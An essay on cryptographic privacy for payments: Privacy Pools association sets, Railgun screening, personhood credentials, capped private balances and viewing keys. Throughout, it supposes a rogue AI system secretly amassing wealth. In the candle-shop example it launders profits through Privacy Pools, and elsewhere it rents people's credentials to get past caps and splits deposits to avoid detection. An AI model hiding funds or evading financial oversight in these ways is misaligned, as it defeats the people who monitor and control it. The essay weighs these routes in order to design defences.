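A person withdrawing from Tornado Cash publishes U with a zero-knowledge proof that they know a secret that gives U and whose coin ID is in the tree. Privacy Pools adds one condition. The user names an association set, a list of deposits with its own tree and its own root, and proves all of the following about one secret s:

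- hash(s + 2) equals the published nullifier U;
- hash(s + 1) is in the tree of all deposits, which has root R;
- the same hash(s + 1) is in the tree of the association set, which has root R_A.

Without the condition about R, someone could invent a coin ID, put it in a list of their own and withdraw money they had never deposited. The condition about R_A lets anyone see which deposits the money might have come from. The user has as much privacy as in Tornado Cash if the association set contains every deposit, and none if it contains only their own.

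Users who keep their secrets can later prove membership of a different set, perhaps because a merchant trusts another list. They can also show a bank exactly which deposit a withdrawal came from. To stop the bank from passing this on, Buterin and colleagues suggest proving that at least one of three statements is true: the withdrawal came from that deposit, the bank made the proof, or the proof is more than ten seconds old. The bank receives the proof immediately and knows it did not make it, so it can conclude that the money came from that deposit. Anyone who saw the proof later would learn nothing from it, because the third statement would be true by then.

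### Alice, Bob, Carl, David and Eve

Suppose five people each deposit one coin. Alice, Bob, Carl and David are honest, but Eve stole hers. The theft is visible on the public ledger, although nobody knows Eve's real name. Each person later withdraws to a new address.

Alice wants a large association set, because she hides among its members. But an exchange might refuse her coin if the set includes a thief. So she chooses {Alice, Bob, Carl, David}, and the other three honest users do the same. Eve can't make a proof for that set, because her coin ID isn't in its tree. The best she can do is name all five deposits.

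An observer now sees four withdrawals from the set of four and one from the set of five. The four honest deposits account for those four withdrawals, so the remaining one must be Eve's. She revealed nothing herself, but the others exposed her by showing that their money wasn't hers. Each of them is still hidden among four people.

The elimination is complete only once all the honest users have withdrawn. If David left his coin in the pool, there would be three withdrawals from the set of four and one from the set of five. An observer who thought every matching of withdrawals to deposits equally likely would give only a 50% chance that the withdrawal from the set of five was Eve's. In practice, they would suspect her more strongly, since an honest user has no reason to include a thief's deposit in their set.

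Economists call this a separating equilibrium because honest and dishonest users, each acting in their own interest, behave differently. The equilibrium depends on people agreeing about which deposits are bad. If the fifth coin belonged to a banned opposition party, Bob and Carl might include it on purpose. If two countries keep different lists, a user can prove that a deposit is on both. A user whom only one country approves would have to choose where to spend the money.

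### Who makes the lists

Hardly anyone would check thousands of deposits before making a withdrawal, so Buterin and colleagues expect users to rely on association set providers, who compile the sets for them. A provider can work by inclusion, listing only deposits that evidence suggests are safe, or by exclusion, listing everything except deposits that evidence suggests are bad. The proof is the same either way, but only a set built by exclusion would contain a deposit nobody knows anything about.

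The paper recommends that a provider publish the root of each set on the blockchain. Otherwise the provider could give every user a slightly different set and identify them by which one they used. The provider should also publish the whole set, so that users can make their proofs on their own devices without telling the provider which deposit is theirs.

New deposits need a waiting period because a theft may take time to be discovered and reported. In one of the paper's examples, the provider admits each deposit after seven days unless it has found a link to a large theft or a sanctioned address. The delay is awkward for people who want to pass money on quickly, so the paper proposes that each payer give the recipient enough information to prove the coin's recent history.

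Providers also face a choice between large sets and accurate ones. Suppose one deposit in 500 is stolen money that the provider has missed. A set of 50 deposits would have about a 90% chance of containing no stolen money, but a set of 5,000 would probably contain about ten stolen deposits. When the provider found and removed them, honest users might have to prove their withdrawals again against the new set. The small set avoids most of this trouble but leaves each user with only 49 others to hide among.

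A provider can use criteria other than theft. A group of banks could list only deposits from their own identified customers. A withdrawal would then show that one of the banks had checked the owner's identity, without revealing who the owner was. The paper also suggests having an AI score each deposit for risk, or limiting how much each verified person can add per month. Such a limit raises separate problems about proving personhood.

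### The record since 2025

The start-up 0xbow, whose investors included Buterin, launched Privacy Pools on Ethereum in March 2025. The Block's *0xbow unveils ‘Privacy Pools,’ a new blockchain privacy tool* quotes Soleimani calling it "Privacy for the good guys". Godbole (2025) reported that users could at first deposit only between 0.1 and 1 ETH, Ethereum's own coin. By the time 0xbow raised another $3.5 million, the protocol had handled about $6 million for more than 1,500 users, according to The Block's *0xbow raises $3.5 million seed round for Ethereum Foundation-backed Privacy Pools project*.

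Privacy Pools has grown since then but is still small. It held $2.67 million at the end of 2025 and about $9.2 million on 4 December 2026, according to DefiLlama, a site that tracks money in blockchain protocols. The later figure is 1.3% of the money in the privacy protocols that the site follows. On Ethereum, where nearly all activity takes place, users have made about 7,830 deposits worth $29.8 million, according to L2BEAT's *Privacy Pools*, an analysis of the protocol's safety.

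Even those figures overstate how many people each user hides among, because every type of coin has its own pool. The ETH pool has received about 6,220 deposits, but the wstETH pool has received 45. The pool for USDe, another dollar-linked token, has only ever had one deposit, of $995, so the proof used to withdraw it concealed nothing. The protocol may become more useful if wallets include it automatically. EconoTimes names Ambire as one of the first wallets to adopt it.

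In the live version, unlike in the paper, users can't choose among competing lists, because every private withdrawal must use the latest list from 0xbow. Eve could not withdraw privately by naming all five deposits. If 0xbow refused her deposit, she could only withdraw the money publicly, to the address it came from. This kind of withdrawal, which the protocol calls "ragequit", doesn't need 0xbow's permission, so the company can't keep the money of people it refuses.

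0xbow usually approves deposits within hours instead of waiting a week, and it can later withdraw its approval. On 11 March 2026 it posted a list that matched no deposits, which stopped every private withdrawal for two hours. The same day it revoked its approval of all deposits in the token fxUSD, and for 13 days their owners could withdraw them only publicly. Users have deposited $1.75 million of fxUSD in total, and about $700 remains.

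L2BEAT also warns that 0xbow could publish a list containing a single deposit, which would identify whoever withdrew using it. A careful user can check the list's size first, but users still have to place a good deal of trust in one company. This is close to an arrangement the paper opposes, in which a central gatekeeper decides whose deposits may enter. IPTF's *Privacy Pools*, a summary from an Ethereum group that works on privacy for institutions, lists who should define the sets as an unresolved question.

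### Railgun and other designs

Railgun, which is much larger, relies on exclusion. By May 2026 its users had made 122,477 deposits worth about $5.06 billion across several blockchains. Huseynov and colleagues explain that Railgun checks each depositing address against a blocklist, using what its developers call Private Proofs of Innocence. If the address is on the list, the money can only go back to that address. Otherwise the user can spend it inside Railgun, where payments between users reveal neither the parties nor the amounts.

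Fu and colleagues checked how well the blocklist had worked in three real laundering cases. It caught no deposits from 28 of the 37 addresses that thieves had used to deposit stolen money. Two others had deposited some money before the list included them, and Railgun did not recheck those earlier deposits. Three cases are a small sample, and Fu and colleagues chose them because laundering had already been shown. But the cases suggest that an exclusion list mostly stops thieves who are slow or already well known.

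*zkMixer* (2025), a paper proposing a rival design, describes another way round such lists. A thief could put stolen coins through the mixer once without a proof of innocence, withdraw them to a new address, and deposit them again from there. The new address has no visible connection with the theft, so the thief could then truthfully prove that it isn't on the list. Privacy Pools is better protected against this because a refused deposit can't leave privately, and 0xbow may ask people who bring coins from Tornado Cash to prove which group of deposits the coins came from.

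*Proof of Source of Funds* (2026) would go further and admit only deposits funded entirely by approved sources. This reverses the burden of proof, so an honest person paid by strangers might have no approved source to show.

Investigators can also look for careless use of a mixer instead of relying on its lists. *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash* (Cristodaro, 2025) traced between 5.1% and 12.6% of withdrawals to their deposits, mostly because people reused addresses or sent money directly between their deposit and withdrawal addresses. Huseynov and colleagues used similar clues, along with timing and unusual amounts, to link 17.65% of Railgun withdrawals to particular deposits. These are links between addresses, and some may be wrong.

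Serious criminals make fewer of these mistakes. When Fu and colleagues tried three common methods of this kind on 27 laundering cases, the best found a link in only four. An AI system could presumably follow the same precautions every time, since it wouldn't get bored or forget which wallet it was using.

Fu and colleagues did better by training software on the pattern of payments before and after the mixer. In tests on thefts excluded from the training data, about 96% of the transactions it flagged were laundering. Laundering made up nearly a third of their data, though, so a smaller share of alerts would be correct if laundering were rarer. The software also found four incidents worth over $15 million in January 2026. But it was trained on documented thefts, and there are hardly any documented cases of AI wealth to train on.

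### Proving where money came from and who controls it

An AI system that stole its money would be in Eve's position. The AI agents that Xiao and colleagues tested could rob smart contracts, and such a robbery is visible on the ledger. If the victims reported it promptly, 0xbow could refuse the deposit, and the AI system would have to leave the stolen money in public view. In the cases that Fu and colleagues studied, stolen money took a median of 10.5 days to reach the mixer, which would have given a provider plenty of time to learn of the theft. But a program could make the deposit within a minute of the theft and might get approval the same day.

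0xbow could, however, approve money that an AI system earned lawfully. Suppose the AI system running the neglected candle shop takes $20,000 of the profit, buys dollar-backed tokens through the owner's account at an exchange, and deposits them in Privacy Pools. 0xbow sees that the tokens came from a regulated exchange, finds no connection to any theft, and approves the deposit. The AI system then withdraws $4,000 to each of five new addresses. Each withdrawal carries a proof that correctly shows the money came from an approved deposit.

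An investigator following the shop's coins and adding up the balances would lose track of them at that point. Privacy Pools therefore makes lawful AI wealth harder to find. Tornado Cash would also hide the trail, but an exchange may reject coins from it, while coins from Privacy Pools come with a proof that they came from a set of deposits that excludes known illicit ones.

| How the AI system got its money | What a provider could find | Likely decision on the deposit |
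|---|---|---|
| Theft that the victims have reported | The stolen coins, on the public ledger | Refusal |
| Theft that nobody has noticed yet | Nothing suspicious | Approval, and perhaps revocation too late |
| Gifts to a well-known AI's public wallet | The AI's name | Approval, unless the rules exclude AI systems |
| Profits from a neglected owner's shop | A lawful business and an identified owner | Approval |
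| Payments from other agents for data | Small sums from many unnamed wallets | Approval under exclusion, perhaps refusal under inclusion |

The proof doesn't show who controls the money, because it requires only knowledge of s. The shop's owner could deposit the money and then give the AI system the recovery phrase from which the secrets derive, and the ledger would not show the handover. Even a list restricted to identified bank customers would establish only that a bank had once checked the depositor. IPTF therefore warns that Privacy Pools is not an identity system.

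The size of a transfer can still help reveal AI wealth, because the protocol keeps deposits, withdrawals, amounts and times public. The average deposit of USDT, the most heavily used dollar-backed token in the pools, has been about $20,000. Anyone who deposited $1 million, about fifty times that, and withdrew it all at once would have very few others to hide among. To stay hidden, an AI system with a fortune would have to move it in small pieces over a long time or wait for the pools to grow. The developers want as many users as possible, so this safeguard is temporary.

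### Could a set exclude rogue agents?

A provider could easily publish a list that left out every deposit linked to a known rogue AI system. The proof would work as it does for stolen coins. If Alice and the others used this list, they would show that their money did not come from the AI system, and the system's own withdrawals would stand out.

Somebody would first have to know which addresses belonged to the AI system. A system that sells data or candles has no victims to report it. The information would more likely come from outside the payment system, for example from an AI company that lost control of a model and found a wallet address in the logs. The address would be useful, but the AI system could create a new wallet in a fraction of a second, so a list of known addresses would help only with money that analysts could still trace from the old wallet.

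The provider would also have to decide how far the taint should spread. If a rogue agent pays 20 suppliers, each of them pays 20 others, and each of those pays 20 more, the last round alone reaches 8,000 addresses, which is more than the number of deposits Privacy Pools has ever received on Ethereum. Excluding them all would punish people who had never heard of the agent. But if the provider excluded only the agent's own wallets, the agent could pay a friendly supplier and get the money back in another wallet. A hostile AI system could also contaminate honest people's wallets, as pranksters did after the Tornado Cash sanctions when they sent celebrities small, unsolicited sums from the mixer.

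At present, 0xbow would make the decision. The company could reasonably follow a government's list of sanctioned wallets, but it is much harder to establish that no human effectively directs money than that someone stole it. An official who wanted to cut off a protest group could call its donation software a rogue agent, and outsiders would find it hard to prove otherwise. A public body with experience of testing AI systems might judge the technical evidence better than 0xbow. It would need to publish its reasons and let owners appeal, perhaps by showing that they could still pause the agent.

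Wrongly excluding someone would at least do less harm than wrongly freezing their bank account, because they would keep their money and lose only the ability to withdraw it privately. Having to withdraw publicly might matter a great deal to an AI system, because investigators could then watch its wallet and ask the issuer of any dollar-backed tokens to freeze them. Exclusion could therefore be quite useful after somebody had identified a dangerous AI system, but it would not identify the system.

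AI systems would also be hard to expose by elimination, as Eve was. This would work only if nearly all human users proved that their deposits belonged to people. Those who refused on principle would be grouped with the AI systems, and an AI system could leave that group by using credentials a person had lent it.

### The EU's ban from July 2027

From 10 July 2027, an EU regulation adopted in 2024 will ban banks, other financial firms and cryptocurrency companies from keeping anonymous accounts. The ban also covers accounts that let customers hide their transactions, including through what the regulation calls anonymity-enhancing coins. These coins have built-in features, always on or optional, that make transfers anonymous. The definition fits both Monero, which hides payments by default, and Zcash, which lets users choose.

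The ban applies to firms that hold accounts for customers, not to makers of wallet software who have no access to or control over users' money, so a European could still use Privacy Pools from a self-hosted wallet. ETH would probably not count as an anonymity-enhancing coin, because the privacy comes from a separate contract. But an exchange that offered private withdrawals through Privacy Pools as a feature of its accounts would be taking a serious legal risk, because the regulation makes no exception for obscured transactions that come with a proof of good origin.

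The regulation is less clear about what an exchange should do with coins that have already been through Privacy Pools. It doesn't expressly forbid accepting them, but the exchange must identify the customer and deal with the risks of transfers from self-hosted wallets, which may include asking where the money came from. A proof that the coins came from one of several thousand approved deposits might satisfy some compliance officers, but a more cautious one could ask for a proof that identifies the exact deposit. The customer would then have no privacy from the exchange but would still have it from everyone else.

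Fu and colleagues criticise Railgun for screening deposits but not withdrawals, because the travel rule expects firms to consider both the payer and the recipient. 0xbow likewise screens the depositing address. The travel rule binds firms, not smart contracts, so Privacy Pools isn't breaking it, but a European exchange could not substitute 0xbow's approval for its own checks.

The ban mainly makes it harder for AI systems that hold wealth to deal with regulated firms. An AI system could not open an anonymous account at a European exchange and would need a person's name, as it would at a bank. EU rules already require exchanges to check that a customer controls the self-hosted wallet at the other end of any transfer above €1,000. Customers commonly prove this by signing a message with the wallet's key or sending a tiny payment from it. The AI system running the candle shop could do either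 in the owner's name.

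## Can cryptography cap what each person holds without revealing payments?

The Privacy Pools paper, by Buterin and colleagues, describes a list of approved deposits to which each person can add only one small deposit a month. This rule would slow down an AI system trying to hide a candle shop's profits. The paper doesn't specify the maximum deposit, but if it were $1,000, one person would need 20 months to put $20,000 through the pool.

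The rule resembles many anti-money-laundering laws, which allow more privacy for small payments than for large ones. A smart contract could apply it, so no company would have to judge each deposit as 0xbow does now. But it limits only how fast people add money, so someone could put in $120,000 by depositing $1,000 a month for ten years. Other designs, mostly for central bank digital currencies, limit how much each person holds and still hide the balance from everyone except its owner.

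### One deposit a month

To enforce the monthly rule, the contract has to recognise a person who comes back too soon without learning who they are. It can do this with a nullifier that includes the month. In simplified form, the depositor's software computes

code = hash(s, month)

where s is a secret number that belongs to the depositor's digital proof of being a person. The depositor publishes the code, with a zero-knowledge proof that it came from a genuine secret. A second deposit in December would produce the same code, and the contract would reject it. In January the code would be completely different, and nobody without s could tell that the same person had made both deposits.

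*How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) had presented a more general version long before, in which the holder can use a credential anonymously up to n times in each period. One way to picture this is as a counter added to the calculation. If n is 4, the holder can use each of the numbers 1 to 4 once a month, and proves that the number is in that range without revealing which one it is. A fifth use in the same month would have to reuse a number and so repeat an earlier code.

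Buterin and colleagues also suggest a stricter list, open only to members of a community who trust one another and agree to give each other privacy. An AI system might find it hard to join such a community, but so would a person with few connections.

Neither version works if one person can obtain ten secrets. Somebody has to make sure that each person gets only one.

### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements for these anonymous proofs that somebody is a real and distinct person. An issuer must give each person at most one credential. The holder must also appear under a different pseudonym at every service, with no way for anyone to link these pseudonyms, even if the issuer and all the services compare records.

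To enrol, a person does something that is hard to fake from a distance, such as turning up at an office or presenting a physical document. A state could offer a credential to everyone with a tax number. Other issuers might scan people's eyes, or ask existing members to vouch for new ones. The issuer stores only enough about each person to notice if they enrol twice. After enrolment, the holder's phone can produce zero-knowledge proofs for any service that asks.

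In 2024, AI systems could not pass as a person offline or break the best cryptography, and Adler and colleagues relied on both limits. An AI system doesn't need to do either if a person lends it a credential, so Adler and colleagues wanted credentials to expire or holders to verify themselves again from time to time. This would defeat a thief, but a willing lender could renew the credential and lend it to the AI system again.

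Buterin noted in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025) that World ID, a similar system that scans people's eyes, had recently passed 10 million users. That was roughly one person in 800, so a cap that relied on World ID alone would have shut out nearly everybody. He also mentioned a Taiwanese government project that used zero-knowledge proofs, growing interest in these proofs in the EU's digital identity work, and several programs that let people make them from a passport.

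### Adding up money that nobody can see

Limiting what people hold is harder than limiting what they deposit. In a system like Zcash, a person's money consists of separate hidden coins, and nobody else can tell which coins have the same owner. Beer, Zingg and colleagues point out in *PayOff* (2024) that this makes a holding limit difficult to enforce. Many designs limit payments instead.

Three of the researchers behind the n-times credential also designed a form of electronic cash in 2006 that limits how much a person can spend anonymously with each merchant. Users stay anonymous unless they spend a coin twice or exceed the limit. If they exceed it, the system can reveal their identity and their other payments. An AI system could avoid this by spreading its spending across merchants, since 20 merchants would let it spend 20 times the limit.

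PRCash, a later design, limits how much a person can receive anonymously in a given period. A regulator sets the limit, and users who stay within it can choose whether to make each payment anonymous. Creating a typical payment takes less than a tenth of a second.

*UTT* (Tomescu, Bhat and colleagues, 2022) gives each user a monthly "anonymity budget" for sending money. Once a user spends it, further payments either become public or go through an audit, whose rules the operators can choose. The system handled almost 1,000 payments a second, and more than 10,000 when the researchers divided the work among 60 groups of computers. Israel's central bank has piloted it.

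A person could stay within these monthly budgets and still save without limit. To cap savings, a system needs something closer to a bank account, with one balance that includes all of a person's money. *Platypus* (Wüst, Kostiainen and colleagues, 2021) proposes a central bank currency with such accounts, in which only the user knows the balance. *Pisces* (2023), a paper about private cryptocurrency exchanges, says *Platypus* limits both what people hold and what they receive.

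PayOff, which shares some authors with Platypus, extends the idea to payments between two people who are both offline. It is based on the EU's proposed law for a digital euro, which includes a holding limit. The limit is there because commercial banks might collapse if people could move all their savings to the central bank overnight, and it has nothing to do with crime or AI.

### A hidden balance with a ceiling

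Suppose that the cap, C, is $10,000 and Bob has a balance, b, of $9,400. His phone puts the balance into a commitment, a scrambled value that conceals its contents but that Bob cannot later pass off as containing a different balance:

M = commit(k, C, n, b; r)

Here k is Bob's secret key, n is the number of payments he has sent, and r is a random number that prevents anyone from guessing the contents. The full design includes a few more items, such as when Bob last synchronised his account. The central bank has signed M without seeing the balance inside.

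Alice now pays Bob an amount, v, of $500:

1. Bob's phone requests $500. It also sends a disguised version of M, which ties the payment to his account as it stands.
2. Alice's phone subtracts $500 from her own hidden balance and makes a new commitment. It proves that she had at least $500 and that she changed nothing else improperly.
3. Bob's phone checks Alice's proof, adds the money and makes his new commitment, M′ = commit(k, C, n, b + v; r′).
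4. Bob's phone proves that the bank had signed M and Alice's new commitment, that M′ has the same key and cap as M, that his balance rose by exactly what Alice paid, and that b + v ≤ C.
5. The central bank checks this proof and signs M′.

Bob's new balance is $9,900, so the proof works. If David then tried to pay him $200, the balance would be $10,100. Bob's phone could not produce a valid proof, and the bank would not sign the new commitment. The bank never learns Bob's balance, the size of a payment or who paid whom. In PayOff, the last two steps may happen days later, when someone reconnects to the internet. Bob can spend the $500 in the meantime by passing on the unfinished paperwork with his payment.

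Bob might try to evade the cap by accepting ten payments and leaving them uncollected. This fails because each payment is tied to the commitment he had when he requested it. Once he collects one, his commitment changes and he can no longer collect the other nine.

He might also go back to an old commitment with a lower balance and carry on from there, as if the later payments had never happened. He would have to break into the secure chip in his phone first, but people have broken such chips before. PayOff therefore attaches a serial number and a tag to every payment he sends. The tag is

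T = id + M′ × x

where id is Bob's identifier at the central bank and x is a secret number computed from his key and his count of payments. One tag reveals nothing, because the bank doesn't know x. But if Bob spends from two versions of his account, he will eventually make two payments with the same serial number, the same x and different commitments. That gives the bank two equations with two unknowns. In a toy example with commitments of 3 and 4, the tags might be 22 and 27. Subtracting one from the other gives x = 5, so Bob's identifier is 22 − 3 × 5 = 7. The bank can identify him without a master key that would open honest users' accounts too.

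The system is fast enough for everyday use. Beer and colleagues found that a laptop took about 0.08 seconds to make the proof that includes the cap, and 0.3 seconds for a whole payment. They estimate that a central bank with 35 processor cores could handle 5,000 payments a second, roughly the average rate of credit card payments in the United States in 2021. They did not measure network delays. Payments also slow down the longer someone stays offline, and after six months a payment would take almost five seconds.

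Central banks have shown less interest in these methods than the results might justify. *Central Bank Digital Currencies* (2026) reviewed a range of projects and found that most used little or no recognisable privacy technology beyond standard encryption and digital signatures.

A proof can cap only what each account holds. Bob's identifier comes from a key he chose himself, so with a second key he would have a second identifier and could hold another $10,000. To cap his total holdings, the central bank has to check at enrolment that he doesn't already have an account, using either his identity documents or a personhood credential.

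### Over the limit

The designs treat people who reach the limit very differently:

| Design | What it limits | What happens above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly rule for Privacy Pools (Buterin and colleagues) | Deposits each month | The list accepts nothing more from that person until the next month |
| Electronic cash of 2006 | Anonymous spending with each merchant | The user may lose anonymity, for other payments too |
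| PRCash | Anonymous receipts in each period | Further receipts are not anonymous |
| UTT (Tomescu and colleagues) | Anonymous payments sent each month | Further payments are public or audited |
| PayOff (Beer and colleagues) | The balance | The recipient cannot add the money to the account |

People would need a second account alongside a capped one, because otherwise someone who sold a car for $15,000 could not accept the money. *Designing a Central Bank Digital Currency with Support for Cash-Like Privacy* (Gross, Sedlmeir and colleagues, 2021) proposes giving people both private and transparent accounts. Zero-knowledge proofs would limit the private account's balance, transfers and turnover, and the car money would go into the transparent one. Legal, economic and technical experts interviewed for the paper thought such a system could comply with regulations. An AI system with $1 million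 would have to put most of it where a bank could see it, or spread it over at least 100 private accounts. There is a separate dispute about who should be able to open the records of people above the cap.

The limit on turnover matters as much as the limit on the balance. Without it, an AI system could receive $9,000 every morning and spend it on computers by the evening. It would spend about $3.3 million a year without ever exceeding the $10,000 ceiling.

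### Renting other people's limits

An AI system could exceed the cap by paying people to lend it their credentials. At a cap of $10,000, holding $1 billion would take 100,000 credentials. Renting them at $50 a month each would cost $5 million a month, or 6% of the fortune per year. That is expensive, but no worse than the fees and losses some investors accept.

The $50 is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it and on the cap. The table gives the monthly rent on $1 billion:

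| Cap per person | Credentials needed | At $10 a month each | At $50 a month each | At $200 a month each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1,000,000 | $10 million (1%) | $50 million (5%) | $200 million (20%) |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | $1 million (0.1%) | $5 million (0.5%) | $20 million (2%) |
| $100,000 | 10,000 | $100,000 (0.01%) | $500,000 (0.05%) | $2 million (0.2%) |

The percentages are the rent divided by the cap, so they would be the same for a fortune of any size. A low cap makes hoarding costly, but it also pushes more of people's ordinary savings into accounts that a bank can watch. With a $1,000 cap, many people could not pay their housing rent privately.

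Keeping the scheme secret would probably be harder for the AI system than paying for it. Suppose each lender has a 1 in 10,000 chance every month of telling the police. With 100,000 lenders, the police would hear from about ten of them a month. One report might expose only one account, but ten a month would show that somebody was renting credentials on a large scale. An AI system with just $100,000 would need ten lenders and $500 a month, and at the same rate it could expect one report in about 83 years. A cap is therefore much better at preventing a huge hidden fortune than a small one, though even $100,000 would rent a fair number of computers.

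Lenders might also steal. An AI system that left $10,000 in a stranger's account would be trusting them with 200 times the monthly rent. *eCash 2.0* (Chaum and Moser, 2022) describes a system that is designed to keep lenders able to steal. Users can always undo the anonymity of money withdrawn from their own account, and they cannot give up this ability. A lender can therefore spend the money before the borrower does or, if the borrower has already spent it, reveal where.

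This seems a better defence than asking lenders to be honest, because it works on the dishonest ones. The AI system could reduce its losses by keeping only $1,000 in each account, but then it would need ten times as many accounts. It might do better with people who believed they were working for a normal company and did not know the money was worth stealing. The design also has a drawback for honest users, because a government could insist that they reveal where their money had gone, knowing that they were able to.

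### What a cap leaves out

An AI system does not have to keep its money in a currency with a cap. A perfect holding limit on the digital euro would not stop it from holding a billion dollars' worth of Bitcoin in a self-hosted wallet. The limit would matter only if the AI system needed digital euros to buy something, and even then the system could convert a little Bitcoin at a time.

Wealth can also take forms that no payment system counts. An AI system could buy gold, lend money to a friendly company, or pay a cloud provider in advance for next year's computing. The last of these would reduce its balance to zero but bring it closer to having the computing power that makes AI wealth dangerous. To prevent all of this, a state would have to ban most other stores of value or record who owns them, which would remove more privacy than the cap was meant to preserve.

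Companies are harder to cap because they have good reasons to hold large sums. A firm with 200 employees might need $800,000 on payday, so applying the cap to companies would make ordinary business impossible. But if companies were exempt, an AI system could form one or use one whose owner had stopped paying attention. Companies should probably be allowed only transparent accounts, but this may not be enough to detect the AI system, since the neglected candle shop already has a transparent account and its bank noticed nothing.

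The cap does not reveal who controls an account, either. An AI system with the shop owner's phone and credential could run a private account in the owner's name without paying rent.

### Buterin's objection to a single identity

The monthly rule in the Privacy Pools paper requires each person to have only one identity. In a later essay on digital identity, Buterin argues against systems that strictly enforce this, even when zero-knowledge proofs hide which person is which. He agrees that such proofs are a great improvement on showing a passport to every website, but he thinks most of the remaining danger comes from limiting each person to one identity.

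His first worry is that people could no longer open a second account under a pseudonym if a social media company accepted only one account per proven person. People who want to keep part of their life separate usually do this now, and he thinks an average person can fairly easily get about five Google accounts. He also worries that a government or an employer could force somebody to reveal the secret number behind their identity and use it to find all their accounts. The United States already requires some visa applicants to make their social media accounts public.

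Mistakes would be more serious too. Stateless people have no passport, and dual citizens have two. An injury can stop an eye or hand scanner from recognising someone, and a hostile government could issue millions of false identities.

Buterin was writing mainly about social media, voting and free services. His worry about pseudonyms is weaker for money, because a payment in PayOff does not carry a lasting name that shops could use to build a profile, but coercion is a greater worry. With ordinary cash or several wallets, a woman saving to leave a violent husband can show him some of her money and hide the rest. If he knows that the law allows each person exactly one private account, he can demand to see it and know that he has seen everything. Mistakes would also do more harm, since anyone the system wrongly rejected would have no private digital money at all.

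### A cap with several identities per person

Buterin suggests as an ideal that N identities should cost N². He thinks identities should not be free, and that a flat price is not enough because a rich person could buy as many as they liked. He reasons from voting, where somebody with ten times the resources can buy ten times the votes, and each vote is worth ten times as much to them because they have more at stake. They gain 100 times as much, so the price should also rise with the square of the number bought.

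With a cap of $10,000 per wallet and a unit price of $1, this pricing would charge ordinary people little and hoarders a lot. Five wallets would cost $25. Holding $1 million would take 100 wallets and cost $10,000, or 1% of the money. Holding $100 million would take 10,000 wallets and cost the full $100 million. In general, holding W dollars under a cap of C dollars per wallet would cost (W/C)² dollars at this unit price, so no one could gain by holding more than C² dollars.

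The price can rise only if somebody knows that all the wallets belong to the same buyer. If an AI system rented 10,000 strangers' first wallets, each would look like one person's first wallet, and the price would never rise. At $50 each, renting enough wallets to hold $100 million would cost $500,000 a month, the same as under a strict rule of one identity per person. The strict rule stops people from collecting identities in their own name, but it gives no extra protection against renting.

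This suggests that a rough cap could work without a single identity for everyone. Buterin calls the N² price hard to achieve and proposes approximating it with pluralistic identity, in which no single issuer dominates. People might prove their identity with a passport, an eye scan, or the word of others in their community. If a currency allowed $10,000 for each of four kinds of proof, a person with all four could hold $40,000. An AI system with $1 billion would then need at least 25,000 lenders instead of 100,000. This makes the cap significantly weaker, but the system would still have to keep a lot of people quiet.

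The number of identities should also vary from person to person. Buterin warns that if everybody is known to have exactly five, a bully can demand all five. If some people have two and others have four, a bully cannot tell whether someone has revealed them all. The same uncertainty means that the authorities cannot be sure of the cap on what each person holds.

A cap on money would require stronger proof of personhood than most websites do. IPTF's *Resilient plural identity* describes services that combine several weak signals, such as an e-mail address or a friend's recommendation, into one score, and warns that such signals are easy to forge at scale. The Privacy Pools paper mentions a verified social media account as a possible proof of personhood. That may be enough for a small monthly deposit. But if each account allowed its holder $10,000 and an AI system could create accounts for a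 dollar each, it could get $1 billion of room for $100,000 without renting anyone's identity.

Adding more issuers protects honest people from mistakes, but it also gives an AI system more chances to find a careless issuer. A government that issued a million false identities would create room for $10 billion in holdings, at $10,000 per identity. The currency's operators could limit this damage without seeing any payments by publishing how many credentials each issuer had enrolled. If a country of five million people had enrolled six million, the operators could stop accepting its credentials until it explained the excess.

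## Who should be able to open private financial records?

In the payment system UTT, people who use up their monthly allowance of private payments may have to submit any further payments to an audit. A yes-or-no proof is not enough for the auditor, who must be able to read those payments, or for an investigator who wants to follow one suspect's money. Designers of private payment systems either rely on the owner to show the records or give someone else the power to open them.

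### Viewing keys

The owner of a hidden Zcash address can share a viewing key, which lets someone read the address's payments but not spend its money. According to Electric Coin Company's *Explaining viewing keys*, the key shows the amount, destination address and any attached note for every payment to or from the address. No central authority keeps copies, so anyone who wants the key must get it from someone who has it. The owner can also disclose a single payment and keep the rest hidden.

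According to the Zcash guide ZecHub, a full viewing key shows both incoming and outgoing payments, while an incoming viewing key shows only incoming ones. A charity could publish its incoming key to let donors check the total it had raised. An investigator with an AI system's incoming key would learn how much the system had received, but not whether it had bought computers.

An exchange may ask for the viewing key when a customer deposits coins from a hidden address. If the customer refuses, the exchange can reject the coins. The AI system running the neglected candle shop would probably hand the key over, since the key would show income from candles and payments for wax. But the system could keep other money in a second account and not mention it. *Privacy Coins Under Viewing Key Compromise* (Cinal, 2026) finds that dishonest users of Zcash and two similar currencies can evade monitoring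 efficiently even if they surrender every viewing key.

### Telling one bank

When a bank asks where a withdrawal came from, a Privacy Pools user can choose to show it the exact deposit, using a proof that convinces only the bank because anyone could have forged it ten seconds later. The bank learns the origin of that withdrawal only. Buterin and colleagues expect such requests to be exceptional. They want users to publish all their other proofs, partly so that no screening company can gain a near-monopoly by collecting proofs its competitors can't see.

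The forgeable proof gives users limited protection when a bank's records are stolen. Suppose a hacker steals a bank's note that Alice's $4,000 came from a particular deposit. A blackmailer who bought the note would probably believe it because it came from the bank's own files, even though the hacker couldn't prove it mathematically. The blackmailer could then look up the depositing address on the public ledger.

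Voluntary proofs can expose a person by elimination, as in Eve's case. If investigators traced a payment for a crime to a withdrawal from a pool of 30 people, 29 of them could prove the withdrawal wasn't theirs. Buterin and colleagues point out that this fails when the act is controversial and many of the others support it, because those supporters can all decline to provide proofs.

### Making refusal costly

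*SeDe* (2023), a paper on opening private payments without the owner's help, objects that voluntary disclosure relies on criminals choosing to disclose. An AI system hiding its wealth would also refuse to disclose it, unless refusing meant losing something it wanted.

Owners could be made to choose between opening their records and losing access to their money. In *Privacy-Protecting Regulatory Solutions Using Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, published by a firm that invests in cryptocurrency, Burleson, Korver and Boneh (2022) consider a mixer that checks withdrawals against an updated list of suspicious addresses and blocks any that match. An owner could lift the block by revealing which deposit was theirs. This would help innocent people listed by mistake, but a thief could get money out the same way, which Burleson and colleagues admit would weaken the deterrent. An AI system would have to either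 give up the money or let investigators see where it went. Either result would be useful, but only if somebody had already put the system's address on the list.

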